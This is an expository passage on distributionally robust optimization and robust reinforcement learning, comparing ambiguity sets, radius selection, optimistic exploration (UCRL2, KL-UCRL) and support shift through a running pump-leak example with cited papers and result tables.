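The learner also chooses a decision after seeing the data, and may pick one whose loss the sample happens to understate. A ball that bounds the loss of every decision at once must be larger than a ball for one fixed decision. Lam derives the larger radius from how the losses of different decisions vary together. The derivation requires the family of losses to be simple enough, for example when small changes in the decision cause only small changes in loss. Chan and colleagues prefer sets that contain the true distribution, because the guarantee then holds for any loss function.

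### Separate allowances for error and change

A planner can give sampling error and change a parameter each. Chan and colleagues' likelihood ball widened by total variation does this, with radius r for sampling error and α for change. An unseen outcome then has the upper probability

1 − exp(−r) + α

Suppose the engineer sets r to match the zero-count bound and allows 5% for change. D's upper probability is 0.189 after 20 observations and 0.0515 after 2,000. It approaches 0.05 as the log grows, because more data on the old pumps reduces only the allowance for sampling error. The engineer has to base the 5% on other information, such as the number of liquid-cooled pumps on order.

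In *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions*, Bennouna and Van Parys (2022) use three parameters: r for sampling error, α for the share of records that may be wholly wrong, and a noise set that limits how far measurement error can move the remaining records. They argue that protection against one source of error need not protect against another. For example, the KL divergence between the shifted and original distributions can be infinite even when every measurement is off by only a tiny amount. A Wasserstein ball handles small measurement errors well but may have to be very large to cover sampling error.

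Bennouna and Van Parys assume the corruption happens after sampling, whereas Chan and colleagues assume the distribution changes before sampling. With 2,000 observations and α = 0.05, assuming corruption after sampling raises D's upper probability from 0.0515 to about 0.063. If someone overwrote leaks in 5% of the log's entries, the original sample had a leak rate of 5%, and sampling error makes a true rate of 6.3% plausible. An engineer who trusts the old log but expects new pumps doesn't need to allow for overwritten entries, so 0.0515 is the right figure.

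Bennouna and Van Parys tested their set on 100 stocks from the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They trained each of five methods with 2,000 parameter settings on 90 trading days in 2022 and measured return and risk over the next 60. The best settings of their three-parameter set gave better combinations of return and risk than those of the KL and Wasserstein methods and two standard portfolio methods. The improvement over the KL method is unsurprising, because that method is a special case of theirs. They also picked the best settings using results from the test period, which an investor would not have had in advance.

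Tsang and Shehadeh (2024), in *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity*, take a simpler approach and mix the nominal distribution with the members of a robust set:

(1 − θ) × nominal expected loss + θ × worst-case expected loss

At θ = 0 the mixture is ordinary training, and at θ = 1 it is DRO over the robust set. The mixture is also the worst case over the set of distributions (1 − θ)P̂ + θQ, with Q in the robust set. D's upper probability in this new set is therefore θ times its upper probability in the robust set. If the robust set contains every distribution, the new set is the Huber contamination set with ε = θ.

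With the likelihood ball of radius 0.1 as the robust set and θ = 0.5, the worst-case expected loss in the running example falls from 1.41 to 0.93, and the most the engineer would pay for protection against leaks falls from 0.36 to 0.18. Tsang and Shehadeh prove that raising θ enlarges the set if the robust set contains the line segment from P̂ to each of its members, as divergence and Wasserstein balls do.

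They also prove that, under mild assumptions, some θ makes the optimal value an unbiased estimate of the lowest achievable expected loss. Ordinary training understates that loss on average because it picks the decision that looks best on one sample, while a large robust set overstates it. The θ that balances these errors corrects for sampling error, so it doesn't indicate how many leaks to expect. Even a θ chosen with leaks in mind gives little protection if the robust set shrinks as the amount of data grows.

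### Choosing the radius by validation

The most common way to choose a radius is *validation*, which means training with several radii, testing each resulting decision on held-out data and keeping the radius that performs best. If the held-out data come from the same distribution as the training data, validation favours the radius that works best without a shift.

Suppose protection against leaks costs 0.30. Buying it is the best decision under a likelihood ball of radius 0.1, but not under a small enough ball. On held-out entries from air-cooled pumps, the protection adds 0.30 to the cost of every entry and never prevents a loss, so an engineer who chooses the radius by validation will choose a small one and not buy the protection. If leaks then make up 5% of entries, the engineer has given up a saving of 0.50 to avoid a cost of 0.30. A longer log from the same pumps would only strengthen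 the evidence for the wrong choice.

Validation can help if the held-out data contain a similar change. The engineer could use records from another plant that has switched to liquid-cooled pumps. In the Californian house-price experiment, all the robust methods had smaller average errors in the west when tuned on western data. Li and colleagues note that, without such information, there is no principled way to choose a radius for an unknown shift from the training data.

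A single radius may also be too large in calm periods and too small in volatile ones. In *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Guo (2026) trains a neural network to choose a radius for each day. The network uses recent returns and volatility to produce seven scenarios for the next day's stock returns and the radius of a Wasserstein ball around them. The training objective pushes the radius towards the 90th percentile of forecast errors, while penalizing large radii and poor investment results. A larger radius spreads the portfolio's money more evenly.

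Guo tested this on 20 S&P 500 stocks with data from 2018 to June 2026, holding out the last 515 trading days. The fixed-radius method used the same forecasts with one radius chosen by validation. Tail loss is the average loss over the worst 5% of days.

| Method | Annual return | Tail loss | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 6.9% | 2.18% | none |
| Forecast without a robust set | −25.2% | 4.74% | none |
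| Wasserstein ball around past returns | 4.6% | 2.12% | 7.9 |
| Forecast with fixed radius | 27.5% | 2.66% | 35.4 |
| Forecast with learned radius | 26.3% | 2.64% | 24.3 |

Adding a robust set to the forecasts made an enormous difference, but letting the radius vary made very little difference. The learned radius was smaller on average and did slightly better during market declines, while the fixed radius earned slightly more overall. The fixed radius chosen in validation evidently worked well, perhaps because the validation and test periods had similar kinds of turbulence.

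The learned radius covered 75.5% of forecast errors, short of the 90% target. Guo attributes the shortfall to the penalty on size and the emphasis on investment results, and suggests a further correction when coverage matters. When Guo removed the part of the objective that calibrates the radius, the radius shrank to 1, coverage fell to zero and the portfolio lost 10.6% a year. A learned radius also needs inputs that give some warning of a shift. Rising volatility often precedes large market losses, but a log of air-cooled pumps contains no sign that the plant is about to buy a different kind.

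### When the planner knows the size or direction of the shift

Li and colleagues study planners who know something about the coming shift but not everything. They compare Wasserstein DRO with *robust satisficing*, which replaces the radius with a target loss τ. Robust satisficing chooses the decision with the smallest k such that, for every distribution Q,

expected loss under Q ≤ τ + k × W(Q, P̂)

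The number k, called the *fragility*, limits how fast the expected loss can rise above the target as the distribution moves away from the data. The limit applies to every distribution, however far from the data, but it allows a higher loss under more distant ones.

Li and colleagues bound how much worse each method's decision is than the best decision for the deployment distribution. Leaving out terms that do not depend on τ or the radius, the bounds are

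DRO: L × (distance from the deployment distribution to the ball) + cost of robustness
Satisficing: k × (distance from the training distribution to the deployment distribution) + tolerance

The ball is centred on the distribution that produced the training data. A larger radius shortens the remaining distance, but it also increases the amount by which the worst case in the ball raises the loss of the decision that is best without a shift. A higher target τ lowers k, but it also raises the tolerance, which is the gap between τ and the lowest achievable average loss on the training data. k is never larger than L, the steepest slope of the loss.

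One of their examples has a loss of |1 − xz|, where the decision x lies between 0 and 1 and every training observation is z = 1. Ordinary training chooses x = 1, and so does DRO for any radius below 1. Satisficing with a tolerance of 0.6 chooses x = 0.4. Its loss is 0.6 whether z stays at 1 or moves to 4, while the loss of the other two rises from 0 to 3. The bound for DRO is never lower than the bound for ordinary training in this example, because the penalty for robustness cancels the gain from the shorter distance.

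If the planner knows the size of the shift but not its direction, Li and colleagues set the DRO radius to that size. For satisficing, they set the target to the ordinary decision's worst-case loss within that radius. For the pump log, with D at position 3 and a Wasserstein budget of 0.1, that target is 0.975.

The maximum price worth paying for protection against leaks is 0.225 under DRO, as calculated earlier, and 0.525 under satisficing. Fragility is about 3.7 without protection and at most 3 with it, so protection is the satisficing choice at any price that keeps the average loss on the log within the target. At a price of 0.525, protection recovers its cost only if leaks make up at least 5.25% of next year's entries, compared with 2.25% at a price of 0.225.

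Li and colleagues' theory also favours DRO when only the size of the shift is known, because the ball then contains the deployment distribution and the distance term disappears. They simulated a shop selling two products, each with an average demand of 50. An unsold item costs 1, and a missing item costs 3 or 5, depending on the product. They restricted DRO to shifts in average demand, because an unrestricted Wasserstein ball would leave the order unchanged. Over 500 random shift directions, DRO generally had lower losses than satisficing. Satisficing did worse overall than ordinary training and deteriorated as the shifts grew.

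If the planner knows the direction of the shift but has to guess its size, satisficing can do better than DRO when the guess is far too low. Its distance term is smaller than DRO's if the guessed shift is at most a fraction 1 − k/L of the true one. For example, if k is half of L, the guess can be at most half the true shift. In the two-product simulation, satisficing could beat DRO when the guess was well below the true shift and demand rose mainly for the product with the higher shortage cost. When demand rose mainly for the other product, satisficing worsened quickly as the guess increased, because both robust methods tended to stock the wrong product.

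In a larger simulation with ten stores, costs mattered as much as the guess. Average demand was 20 units per store before the shift. Spread evenly, the shift would have added about 1.3 units per store. Stores could order in advance, move stock between them once demand was known, or place emergency orders at 30 per unit. When the guess was far too low, satisficing had a lower total cost than DRO. When the guess was too high and advance orders cost only 5 per unit, DRO led to such large orders that it did worse than both satisficing and ordinary training. At 20 per unit, DRO's orders were smaller, and it could beat satisficing.

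## Unseen transitions in exploration and in cautious planning

So far the learner has made a single decision from data that someone else collected. An agent that acts repeatedly collects its own data, so the probability it assigns to an unseen outcome can determine whether it ever finds out if that outcome is possible.

The standard model of such an agent is a *Markov decision process*. At each step the agent is in one of S states and picks one of A actions. It receives a reward between 0 and 1 and moves to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. For a pump, the states might be healthy, worn and leaking, and the actions might be to run it or service it. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, and the *value* of a state is the reward the agent can expect from there on. In *reinforcement learning* the agent doesn't know the transition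 probabilities and has to estimate them from experience. Each state-action pair has its own counts, nominal distribution over next states and ambiguity set.

### Optimism as a way to explore

An agent that always follows the best policy under the observed frequencies may never retry a good action if its first few attempts happen to go badly. An optimistic agent instead plans with the most rewarding model in its ambiguity set. It earns a high reward if that model is roughly right, and otherwise it goes where the model predicted rewards, doesn't find them, and gains data that shrink the set. This best-case planning corrects its errors only while the agent keeps collecting data.

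Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into an algorithm called UCRL2. It repeats four steps:

1. Compute the observed frequencies p̂ of next states, and the average reward, for each state and action.
2. Around each p̂, form an L1 ball of radius √(14 S log(2At/δ)/N), where N is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state, t is the number of steps so far and δ is the tolerated chance of failure. Rewards get a similar interval.
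3. Find the policy and the model in the set that together give the highest average reward.
4. Follow that policy until the agent has doubled its experience of some state and action, then start again.

The third step repeatedly updates the state values. Each update needs the best-case distribution in every ball, given the current values. This distribution is easy to find for an L1 ball. UCRL2 adds half the radius to the probability of the most valuable next state, then removes the same amount from the other states, starting with the least valuable.

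Filippi, Cappé and Garivier (2011), in *Optimism in Reinforcement Learning and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, kept this scheme but used a different ball. Their algorithm, KL-UCRL, allows every q with KL(p̂‖q) ≤ C/N, where C depends mainly on the number of states. Despite the algorithm's name, this is the likelihood ball, which, unlike the KL ball, can give unseen outcomes positive probability.

Finding the best case in the likelihood ball takes slightly more work. Let Vᵢ be the value of next state i, and define

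f(ν) = Σ p̂ᵢ log(ν − Vᵢ) + log Σ p̂ᵢ/(ν − Vᵢ)

where both sums run over the next states that the agent has observed. With ε as the radius, the calculation goes as follows:

1. If the most valuable next state is one the agent has never observed, call its value V* and compute f(V*).
2. If f(V*) is less than ε, set ν = V* and give that state probability 1 − exp(−(ε − f(V*))).
3. In all other cases, give unobserved states nothing and find the ν at which f(ν) = ε, which takes a few rounds of Newton's method.
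4. Divide the remaining probability among the observed states in proportion to p̂ᵢ/(ν − Vᵢ).

The number f(V*) is the part of the radius used to reweight observed states before it becomes worthwhile to move any probability to the unobserved one. The second step applies the earlier formula for the upper probability to the rest of the radius.

### A three-state example

Filippi and colleagues illustrate the difference with three possible next states worth 1, 2 and 3. The agent has observed the first 30% of the time, the second 70% of the time and the third never. Here

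f(3) = 0.3 log 2 + 0.7 log 1 + log(0.3/2 + 0.7/1) ≈ 0.045

so the likelihood ball's best case gives the third state some probability only if the radius exceeds 0.045. At a radius of 0.1, the remaining 0.055 gives it 1 − exp(−0.055), or 0.053. The table compares this with the L1 ball of radius √(2ε), the smallest that Pinsker's inequality guarantees will contain the likelihood ball.

| Radius ε | Ball | State 1 (value 1) | State 2 (value 2) | State 3 (value 3, unseen) | Expected value |
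|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nominal | 0.300 | 0.700 | 0 | 1.70 |
| 0.5 | likelihood | 0.112 | 0.523 | 0.365 | 2.25 |
| 0.5 | L1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 2.50 |
| 0.1 | likelihood | 0.167 | 0.780 | 0.053 | 1.89 |
| 0.1 | L1 | 0.076 | 0.700 | 0.224 | 2.15 |
| 0.002 | likelihood | 0.272 | 0.728 | 0 | 1.73 |
| 0.002 | L1 | 0.268 | 0.700 | 0.032 | 1.76 |

At the largest radius, the optimistic model in the L1 ball gives state 1 zero probability, although the agent has reached that state in 30% of its attempts. An optimistic model may reasonably make an unwelcome transition less likely, but ruling out one that has been observed contradicts the data. The likelihood ball always gives observed transitions some probability.

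The other fault is that state 3 always gets some probability under the L1 ball, however small the radius becomes. If no action taken here can lead to state 3, the agent continues to overrate the action because of a transition that does not exist. Under the likelihood ball, the agent stops doing this once there is enough evidence.

The more valuable an unseen state is, the more failed attempts it takes to dismiss it, which is sensible in a search. If state 3 were worth 10 instead of 3, f(V*) would fall to about 0.0014, and the best case would still give the state some probability at a radius of 0.002.

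The algorithms' actual radii make the contrast larger. With three states, two actions, a planned million steps and δ = 0.05, KL-UCRL's constant C is about 38, so it stops giving state 3 any probability after about 840 attempts if the state has value 3, and after about 27,000 if it has value 10. After 840 attempts, UCRL2 still gives state 3 a probability of at least 0.37 and state 1 a probability of zero, although the agent would have reached state 1 about 250 times by then.

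Filippi and colleagues also note that the L1 ball, unlike the likelihood ball, has corners, so its best case can jump from one corner to another after a tiny change in the values. In one of their examples, the frequencies are 0.15, 0.2 and 0.65, and the L1 radius is 0.2. If the values are 0, 0.05 and 1, UCRL2 takes 0.1 from the first state, which leaves that state with 0.05. If the second value drops to −0.05, UCRL2 takes the 0.1 from the second state, and the first keeps its 0.15. In a likelihood ball of radius 0.02, the first state gets about 0.11 in both cases.

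### What the change of ball gained

The experiments compared the two algorithms by *regret*, the reward lost relative to an agent that follows the best policy from the start. Filippi and colleagues set both algorithms' radii so that their regret bounds held with 95% probability, and averaged the results over 20 runs.

In RiverSwim, a standard test, the agent moves along a row of six states. Swimming left always works and eventually leads to a small reward. Swimming right, against the current, succeeds 35% of the time, leaves the agent in place 60% of the time and carries it back 5% of the time. The reward at the far right is much larger. In SixArms, the agent starts in a central state with six actions. Each action leads to a different outer state with some probability, and the agent can stay there and collect that state's reward. The third test used randomly generated processes with ten states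 and five actions, in which each state led to about five others.

KL-UCRL had lower regret than UCRL2 in both standard tests, and Filippi and colleagues found that its advantage was especially large when each state leads to few others. That fits the explanation from the three-state example. No action in the first four states of RiverSwim leads straight to the sixth, and the agent has to learn this to behave well. UCRL2 keeps adding probability to those impossible jumps, which makes it harder to tell which actions make progress.

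The theory was slower to show an advantage. Let D be the *diameter*, the average time needed to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect, using the fastest policy. Jaksch and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, UCRL2's regret after T steps is at most

34 D S √(A T log(T/δ))

They also show that for any algorithm there is some process on which its expected regret is at least 0.015 √(DSAT). KL-UCRL's original bound has the same form as UCRL2's, with a constant of at most 24 and a smaller logarithm. It doesn't improve on that form because its proof uses Pinsker's inequality to replace the likelihood ball with an L1 ball, which discards the tighter treatment of improbable transitions.

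Talebi and Maillard (2018), in *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Undiscounted Reinforcement Learning in MDPs*, avoided that step. Their bound for KL-UCRL replaces most of the dependence on D with V, the variance of the next state's value under each state and action. This variance is small when an action leads only to states of similar value, as in RiverSwim, where one stroke moves the agent one place at most. They computed the quantities that drive the old and new bounds in a slightly modified RiverSwim:

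| States | Range of values × √(SA) | √(sum of variances) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 21.9 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 166.4 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 1,988.3 | 8.5 |

The whole bound improves by less than these figures suggest, because it has other terms, including one proportional to D√T. The bound also requires that every policy eventually visits every state. Talebi and Maillard note that if the agent knows how many next states each action can lead to, KL-UCRL can use smaller balls, which gives a better bound. As far as they know, UCRL2 would get a similar gain only if the agent knew which next states those are.

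Later algorithms often add a bonus to each action's value instead of planning over a divergence ball. *A Unifying View of Optimism in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that planning over such a ball amounts to adding a bonus. For one KL-based set, the bonus is at most twice the square root of the product of the radius and the variance of the next state's value. For tasks that restart every H steps, Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an optimistic form of value iteration has regret of order √(HSAT) over long runs, compared with HS√(AT) for UCRL2.

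All these results assume that the transition probabilities stay the same. If a transition becomes possible only after KL-UCRL has stopped giving it any probability, the agent has no reason to look for it. For a process that can change ℓ − 1 times, Jaksch and colleagues restart UCRL2 at steps i³/ℓ², rounded up, for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each restart discards the old counts and makes every ball wide again, so the agent rechecks transitions it had dismissed. With these restarts, regret grows as T^(2/3) instead of √T, and the agent needs to know ℓ in advance.

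### Guarding against bad transitions

In cautious planning the sign reverses. Suppose the agent trains in a simulator and then works in a real plant, where some transitions may be more likely than in the simulator. A *robust Markov decision process* gives every state and action an ambiguity set U(s, a) centred on the simulator's transition probabilities, and scores each action by its worst case:

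Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + min over P in U(s, a) of E_P[V(next state)]

The sets are usually *rectangular*, so the worst case can use the full radius at every state and action, with no limit on the total across them. The radius stays fixed during training because it accounts for distribution shift, not sampling error.

Changing the value of state 3 in the example from 3 to −10 shows how the balls differ. The agent has still never observed a transition to state 3. A KL ball of radius 0.1 can lower the expected value only by shifting weight from state 2 to state 1, which takes it from 1.70 to 1.49. No radius can take it below 1, however low the value of state 3 is. A total variation ball of radius 0.1 can move 0.1 of the weight from state 2 to state 3, which lowers the expected value to 0.5.

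A total variation ball always includes the catastrophic transition because it lets a fixed amount of probability move to any state. UCRL2's ball does the same, so the algorithm always assigns some probability to a jump to the best state. This is wasteful during exploration once there is enough evidence against the jump, but in deployment it may be the only protection against a transition that the simulator lacks. The ball also covers impossible transitions, since it gives every action in every state the same chance of leading to the worst state the designer has listed.

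### Why support shift can make learning impossible

An agent can include an unseen transition in its ambiguity set and still not know what to do after it. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) show how serious this is with a two-state example in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*. Translated to the plant, the states are a healthy pump, which earns 1 per step, and a leaking pump, which earns 0. In the simulator, which models air-cooled pumps, a healthy pump always stays healthy. A leaking pump can get one of two repairs. One works, say, 90% of the time and the other 50%, but the agent doesn't know which is better. Each episode starts with a healthy pump and lasts three steps.

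With a total variation radius of 0.1, the worst case makes a healthy pump leak with probability 0.1 at the first step. The agent then has one chance to repair it before the last reward. Choosing the wrong repair lowers the worst-case total by 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.04. The agent can't learn which repair is wrong, because no action makes the simulator produce a leak. If two versions of the simulator differ only in which repair is better, any agent has an expected shortfall of at least 0.02 per episode in one of them, which adds up to at least 20,000 over a million episodes.

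Lu and colleagues prove that, for some processes, regret under a total variation ball grows in proportion to ρ × H × K, where ρ is the radius, H the length of an episode and K the number of episodes. They call this the curse of support shift. (Regret here compares worst-case values, not rewards earned in the simulator.) Much of the earlier work had restricted the ball to transitions already possible in training, which rules the problem out by definition.

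*Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (2025) finds the same linear regret when several agents learn together. It also shows that even without support shift, the amount of data needed can depend on the number of joint actions, which multiplies with each added agent.

If the ambiguity set in the two-state problem is a KL ball, a healthy pump cannot leak under any model in the set. The choice of repair therefore never affects the worst case, and the agent has no regret from the first episode. Its regret is zero only because the set excludes leaks, the one thing it could not learn about, so it is no better prepared for a leak than before.

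One remedy is to let the learner start the simulator in any state. Lu and colleagues point out that this makes their example easy, because the learner can start with leaking pumps and try both repairs. A recorded dataset also works if it covers the states likely to matter in deployment. Either way, somebody has to know that leaks are possible and model or record how repairs work on the new pumps.

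The other remedy is to assume that there is nothing to learn after the catastrophe. A *fail state* is one that earns no reward and that the agent can never leave. Since every action there is equally useless, not knowing what to do costs nothing. Lu and colleagues use a slightly weaker assumption, that the worst state has a robust value of zero. The worst-case value over a total variation ball of radius ρ then becomes

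(1 − ρ) × lowest expected value over all P with P(s′) ≤ P̂(s′)/(1 − ρ)

This is the earlier decomposition of total variation into a CVaR term and a worst-outcome term, with the worst outcome fixed at zero. The remaining set contains only transitions the agent can observe in training.

With this assumption, their algorithm learns a policy within η of the best robust value in a number of episodes of order min(H, 1/ρ) × H²SA/η². A larger radius ρ makes learning easier. For episodes of 100 steps, raising ρ from 0 to 0.1 cuts the bound tenfold, because the worst case is then likely to end the useful part of an episode early, so later steps matter less.

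They apply the method to a shop's stock control, where a backlog of orders above some limit puts the shop into a permanent emergency state. A permanent state suits a failure nobody can recover from, but not the leaking pump, which a good repair would put back to work. Assuming the pump could never recover would remove any reason to learn which repair is good.

### Transitions that are rare in training

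Support shift is the extreme case of a more general problem with rare transitions. Lu and colleagues observe that their example stays hard if the simulator produces leaks with probability only 2⁻ᴴ, because the agent then needs exponentially many episodes to see one. KL and χ² balls can't add a transition that the simulator never produces, but they can make a rare one much more common.

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, measure the difficulty by comparing the probability of being in each state at a given step in the worst case with the probability of being there at the same step in training. The largest ratio of the first to the second, over all states, steps and policies, is the *supremal visitation ratio*. It equals 1 when there is no shift and is infinite in the two-state example.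 Their upper and lower bounds on regret over K episodes both grow like the square root of the product of this ratio and K. They also construct processes in which the ratio is exponentially large for each of the total variation, KL and modified χ² sets.

The visitation ratio can become this large even though no single step in a chain of transitions is rare. Suppose a pump passes through 20 stages of wear. At each stage, an inspection catches half of the pumps, and those run well from then on. Only about one pump in a million reaches the last stage, where the agent has to choose between the two repairs. A modified χ² ball of radius 1 and a KL ball of radius log 2 (about 0.69) both contain the distribution in which the inspection always misses. In the worst case, every pump therefore reaches the last stage. The visitation ratio is about a million, and the agent needs about a million episodes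 to see that stage once.

The chain contradicts a claim in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) that rarely visited states cause no such trouble under KL and χ² sets, which handle uncertainty more smoothly than total variation. The paper gives bounds for both sets without any assumption about visits. Its KL bound is consistent with the chain, since it contains the factor exp(2H²) and is inversely proportional to the smallest positive transition probability under the best robust policy. Its χ² bound has neither factor and grows only as the fifth power of H. In a chain of n stages the agent needs about 2ⁿ episodes to see the last stage even once, so the χ² bound can't hold for long chains.

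He et al. show that when there are fail states, the worst case under total variation raises only the probability of reaching them, and every other transition is at most as likely as in training. Any state where a good choice matters therefore comes up at least as often in training as in the worst case. This doesn't hold for KL and χ² balls, because their worst cases can make other bad states more likely.

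Limiting how much each transition probability can grow is not enough by itself, because even if each can at most double, a chain of 20 steps can still become a million times as likely. Lu and colleagues prove a good bound for sets of this kind, but only when the agent discounts future rewards at least as fast as the probabilities can grow. With a limit of doubling, a reward 20 steps away would count for at most a millionth of an immediate one. This cancels the growth, but it also means that the agent gives very little weight to the last stage of wear.

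When He and colleagues made certain states of a small test process harder to reach in training, the visitation ratio rose and the learned policy fell further below the best robust policy. They also trained robust and ordinary agents in one environment and tested them in increasingly altered versions of it. In a process with five states, the ordinary agent's rewards dropped sharply as the alteration grew, and all the robust agents did better than the ordinary one once the size of the alteration passed 0.6. In Frozen Lake, where the agent has to cross ice without falling into a hole, the robust agents did better in most cases. A hole is close to a fail state because falling in ends the attempt.

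## Optimistic prediction and optimistic decisions

An exploring agent collects new data that correct its optimism, but a learner that decides only once does not. Suppose a device would earn the plant 10 each time it worked, but it failed in all 20 trials. Under a likelihood ball of radius 0.1, the best-case probability of success is 0.095, so an optimistic buyer would pay up to 0.95 per use. If the device never works, an agent using KL-UCRL will keep trying it for a while and eventually stop, but a buyer who signs a long contract after the 20 trials will overpay until the contract ends.

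Such optimism does less harm when it applies equally to several options under comparison, which is how a classifier can use it.

### Classifying an unfamiliar input

A classifier can apply Bayes' rule by multiplying each class's share of the training data by the probability of the new input within that class, then dividing by the sum of these products over all classes. Observed frequencies are nearly useless for estimating the probability of the input within a class. If inputs are lists of precise measurements, a new one almost never matches a training input exactly, so the estimate is zero for every class and the rule divides zero by zero.

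Nguyen and colleagues use the input's upper probability instead:

score of class i = (class i's share of the data) × max over Q in Uᵢ of Q(input)

Here Uᵢ is an ambiguity set around the data from class i. They call the second factor the *optimistic likelihood*.

Suppose two sound pumps gave vibration readings of 2 and 4, two faulty ones gave 7 and 13, and a new pump reads 5. Sound and faulty pumps are equally common, so only the upper probabilities matter.

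| Set | Upper probability, sound | Upper probability, faulty | Resulting probability of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed frequencies, or a KL ball | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Likelihood ball, radius 0.2 | 0.181 | 0.181 | 0.50 |
| Same mean and variance | 0.200 | 0.265 | 0.57 |
| Wasserstein ball, budget 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.33 |

The likelihood ball gives every unseen reading the same upper probability, so if all classes have the same radius, the classifier can only repeat each class's share of the data. Setting each radius by the zero-count bound is worse, because the upper probability is then about 3/Nᵢ for a class with Nᵢ examples. This cancels the class's share of the data, so the classifier treats a class with ten examples and one with ten thousand as equally likely.

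The other two sets give different predictions for the new pump. Its reading is 2 standard deviations from the mean of the sound pumps and 1.7 from the mean of the faulty ones, whose readings are more spread out. But it is one unit from the nearest sound pump and two from the nearest faulty one. With a small budget, the Wasserstein score depends only on the nearest example in each class. A larger budget makes the score depend on more distant examples too. At a budget of 5 or more, both upper probabilities are 1, so the data no longer distinguish the classes.

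For a reading of 1,000, the probability of a fault is 0.50 under the Wasserstein ball, 0.90 under the set with a fixed mean and variance, and more than 0.999 under the exponential kernel, a common alternative. The kernel scores a class by averaging exp(−distance) over its examples. A reading that far from both classes provides little evidence for either, so the Wasserstein answer seems the most sensible.

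Nguyen and colleagues prove that, with suitable radii, the combined score over all classes is unlikely to fall below the input's true probability. The guarantee does not cover the ranking of the classes, which determines the prediction.

### Tests of optimistic likelihood

In a simulated test, the learner saw the number of successes in 20 trials and had to infer which of 20 candidate success rates had produced it, given one to ten example counts for each rate. The likelihood ball was usable because counts often repeat. For both the likelihood and Wasserstein balls, the best radius fell as the number of examples grew. At its best radius, the Wasserstein ball did about as well as the exponential kernel.

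Nguyen and colleagues then used 18 standard two-class datasets. They left out the likelihood ball because most test inputs were unseen. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve in percent, averaged over ten trials. A score of 100 means that the classifier ranked every positive case above every negative one.

| Dataset | Exponential kernel | Same mean and covariance | Wasserstein ball |
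|---|---|---|---|
| Fourclass | 99.95 | 82.77 | 100.00 |
| Sonar | 85.66 | 83.49 | 93.85 |
| Seismic Bumps | 74.81 | 75.68 | 65.89 |
| Thoracic Surgery | 54.84 | 64.73 | 56.32 |
| Average over all 18 | 80.6 | 82.1 | 83.0 |
| Datasets on which it did best | 1 | 9 | 8 |

The Wasserstein ball beat the kernel on 14 of the 18 datasets. The comparison with the mean-and-covariance set is harder to judge. The Wasserstein method trained on 75% of the data and tuned its radii by cross-validation. The mean-and-covariance method had nothing to tune and, according to the paper, used all the data for training, which would include the test cases if taken literally. Even so, the mean-and-covariance method scored 82.77 on Fourclass, where both other methods were nearly perfect. This suggests that a mean and a covariance describe some classes badly.

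### A small step towards caution or optimism

A decision-maker has no rival classes to compare, so optimism affects the decision directly. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2021), in *A Data-Driven Approach to Beating SAA Out-of-Sample*, ask whether it can still help when future data come from the same distribution as the sample. ("SAA" stands for sample average approximation, which is ordinary training on the observed frequencies.) They work with a reward f(x, z) instead of a loss, and with a penalty on divergence instead of a radius:

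cautious (δ > 0):  max over x of min over Q of { E_Q[f(x, z)] + D_φ(Q, P̂)/δ }
optimistic (δ < 0):  max over x of max over Q of { E_Q[f(x, z)] − D_φ(Q, P̂)/|δ| }

A δ near zero makes the penalty heavy and keeps Q close to P̂, as a small radius would. At δ = 0 the decision is the ordinary one. In both versions Q can only reweight observed outcomes, so it cannot pop an unseen outcome (give it positive probability).

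The theorem applies to smooth, strictly concave rewards and unconstrained decisions. Under these conditions, if the sample is large enough, some small δ gives a higher average reward on new data than ordinary training, unless a constant ρ is zero. The improvement comes from caution if ρ is positive and from optimism if it is negative.

To see why, picture the true expected reward as a hill over the possible decisions. The ordinary decision varies from sample to sample around a point near the top. Because the hill curves downwards on all sides, this variation costs reward on average, by an amount of order 1/n. Changing δ shifts the average decision and also changes how much the decision varies. The shift costs little, since the ground near the top is almost flat, and its cost grows only with δ². The effect of the change in variation is proportional to δ/n. Together they give

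change in average reward ≈ ρδ/n − κδ²/2

where κ is a positive constant. For small enough δ of the right sign, the first term outweighs the second. The best choice is δ = ρ/(κn), and the gain is ρ²/(2κn²).

Forecasting shows how optimism can steady a decision. Suppose a forecaster predicts a quantity that follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the reward is minus half the squared error. Ordinary training gives the sample mean. With a KL penalty and a small δ, the forecast becomes approximately

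sample mean + (δ/2) × average cubed deviation from the sample mean

One extremely high observation raises both terms, so caution adds to its effect on the forecast, while optimism cancels part of it. Here ρ is −3 and κ is 1, so the forecaster should be optimistic, with δ near −3/n, for a gain of about 4.5/n². The ordinary forecast falls short of the best possible reward by 0.5/n on average. With 1,000 observations, optimism removes about 0.9% of that shortfall.

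### The inventory experiment

Gotoh and colleagues tested the idea on a shop that buys a product at 9 and sells it at 10, with unsold stock worthless. Demand exceeds 250 units by an exponentially distributed amount with mean 10 on nine days in ten, and falls short of 250 by an exponentially distributed amount with mean 60 on the rest. They drew 5,000 datasets of 30 days each and solved the cautious and optimistic problems on each dataset, using a modified χ² penalty. The reward has a kink where the order equals demand, so it violates the theorem's smoothness assumption.

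The ordinary order earned 189 on average. Every cautious setting reduced that average, while the best optimistic setting, δ = −0.0013, raised it to 193.

The shape of the demand distribution explains the direction. Each unit costs the shop 9 and earns a margin of 1, so the shop should order the amount that demand exceeds 90% of the time, which is 250. Observations are close together above 250 but sparse below it, so an order based on 30 days of data can be far too low. Optimism gives more weight to high-demand days, which raises the order into the region where it varies less between samples.

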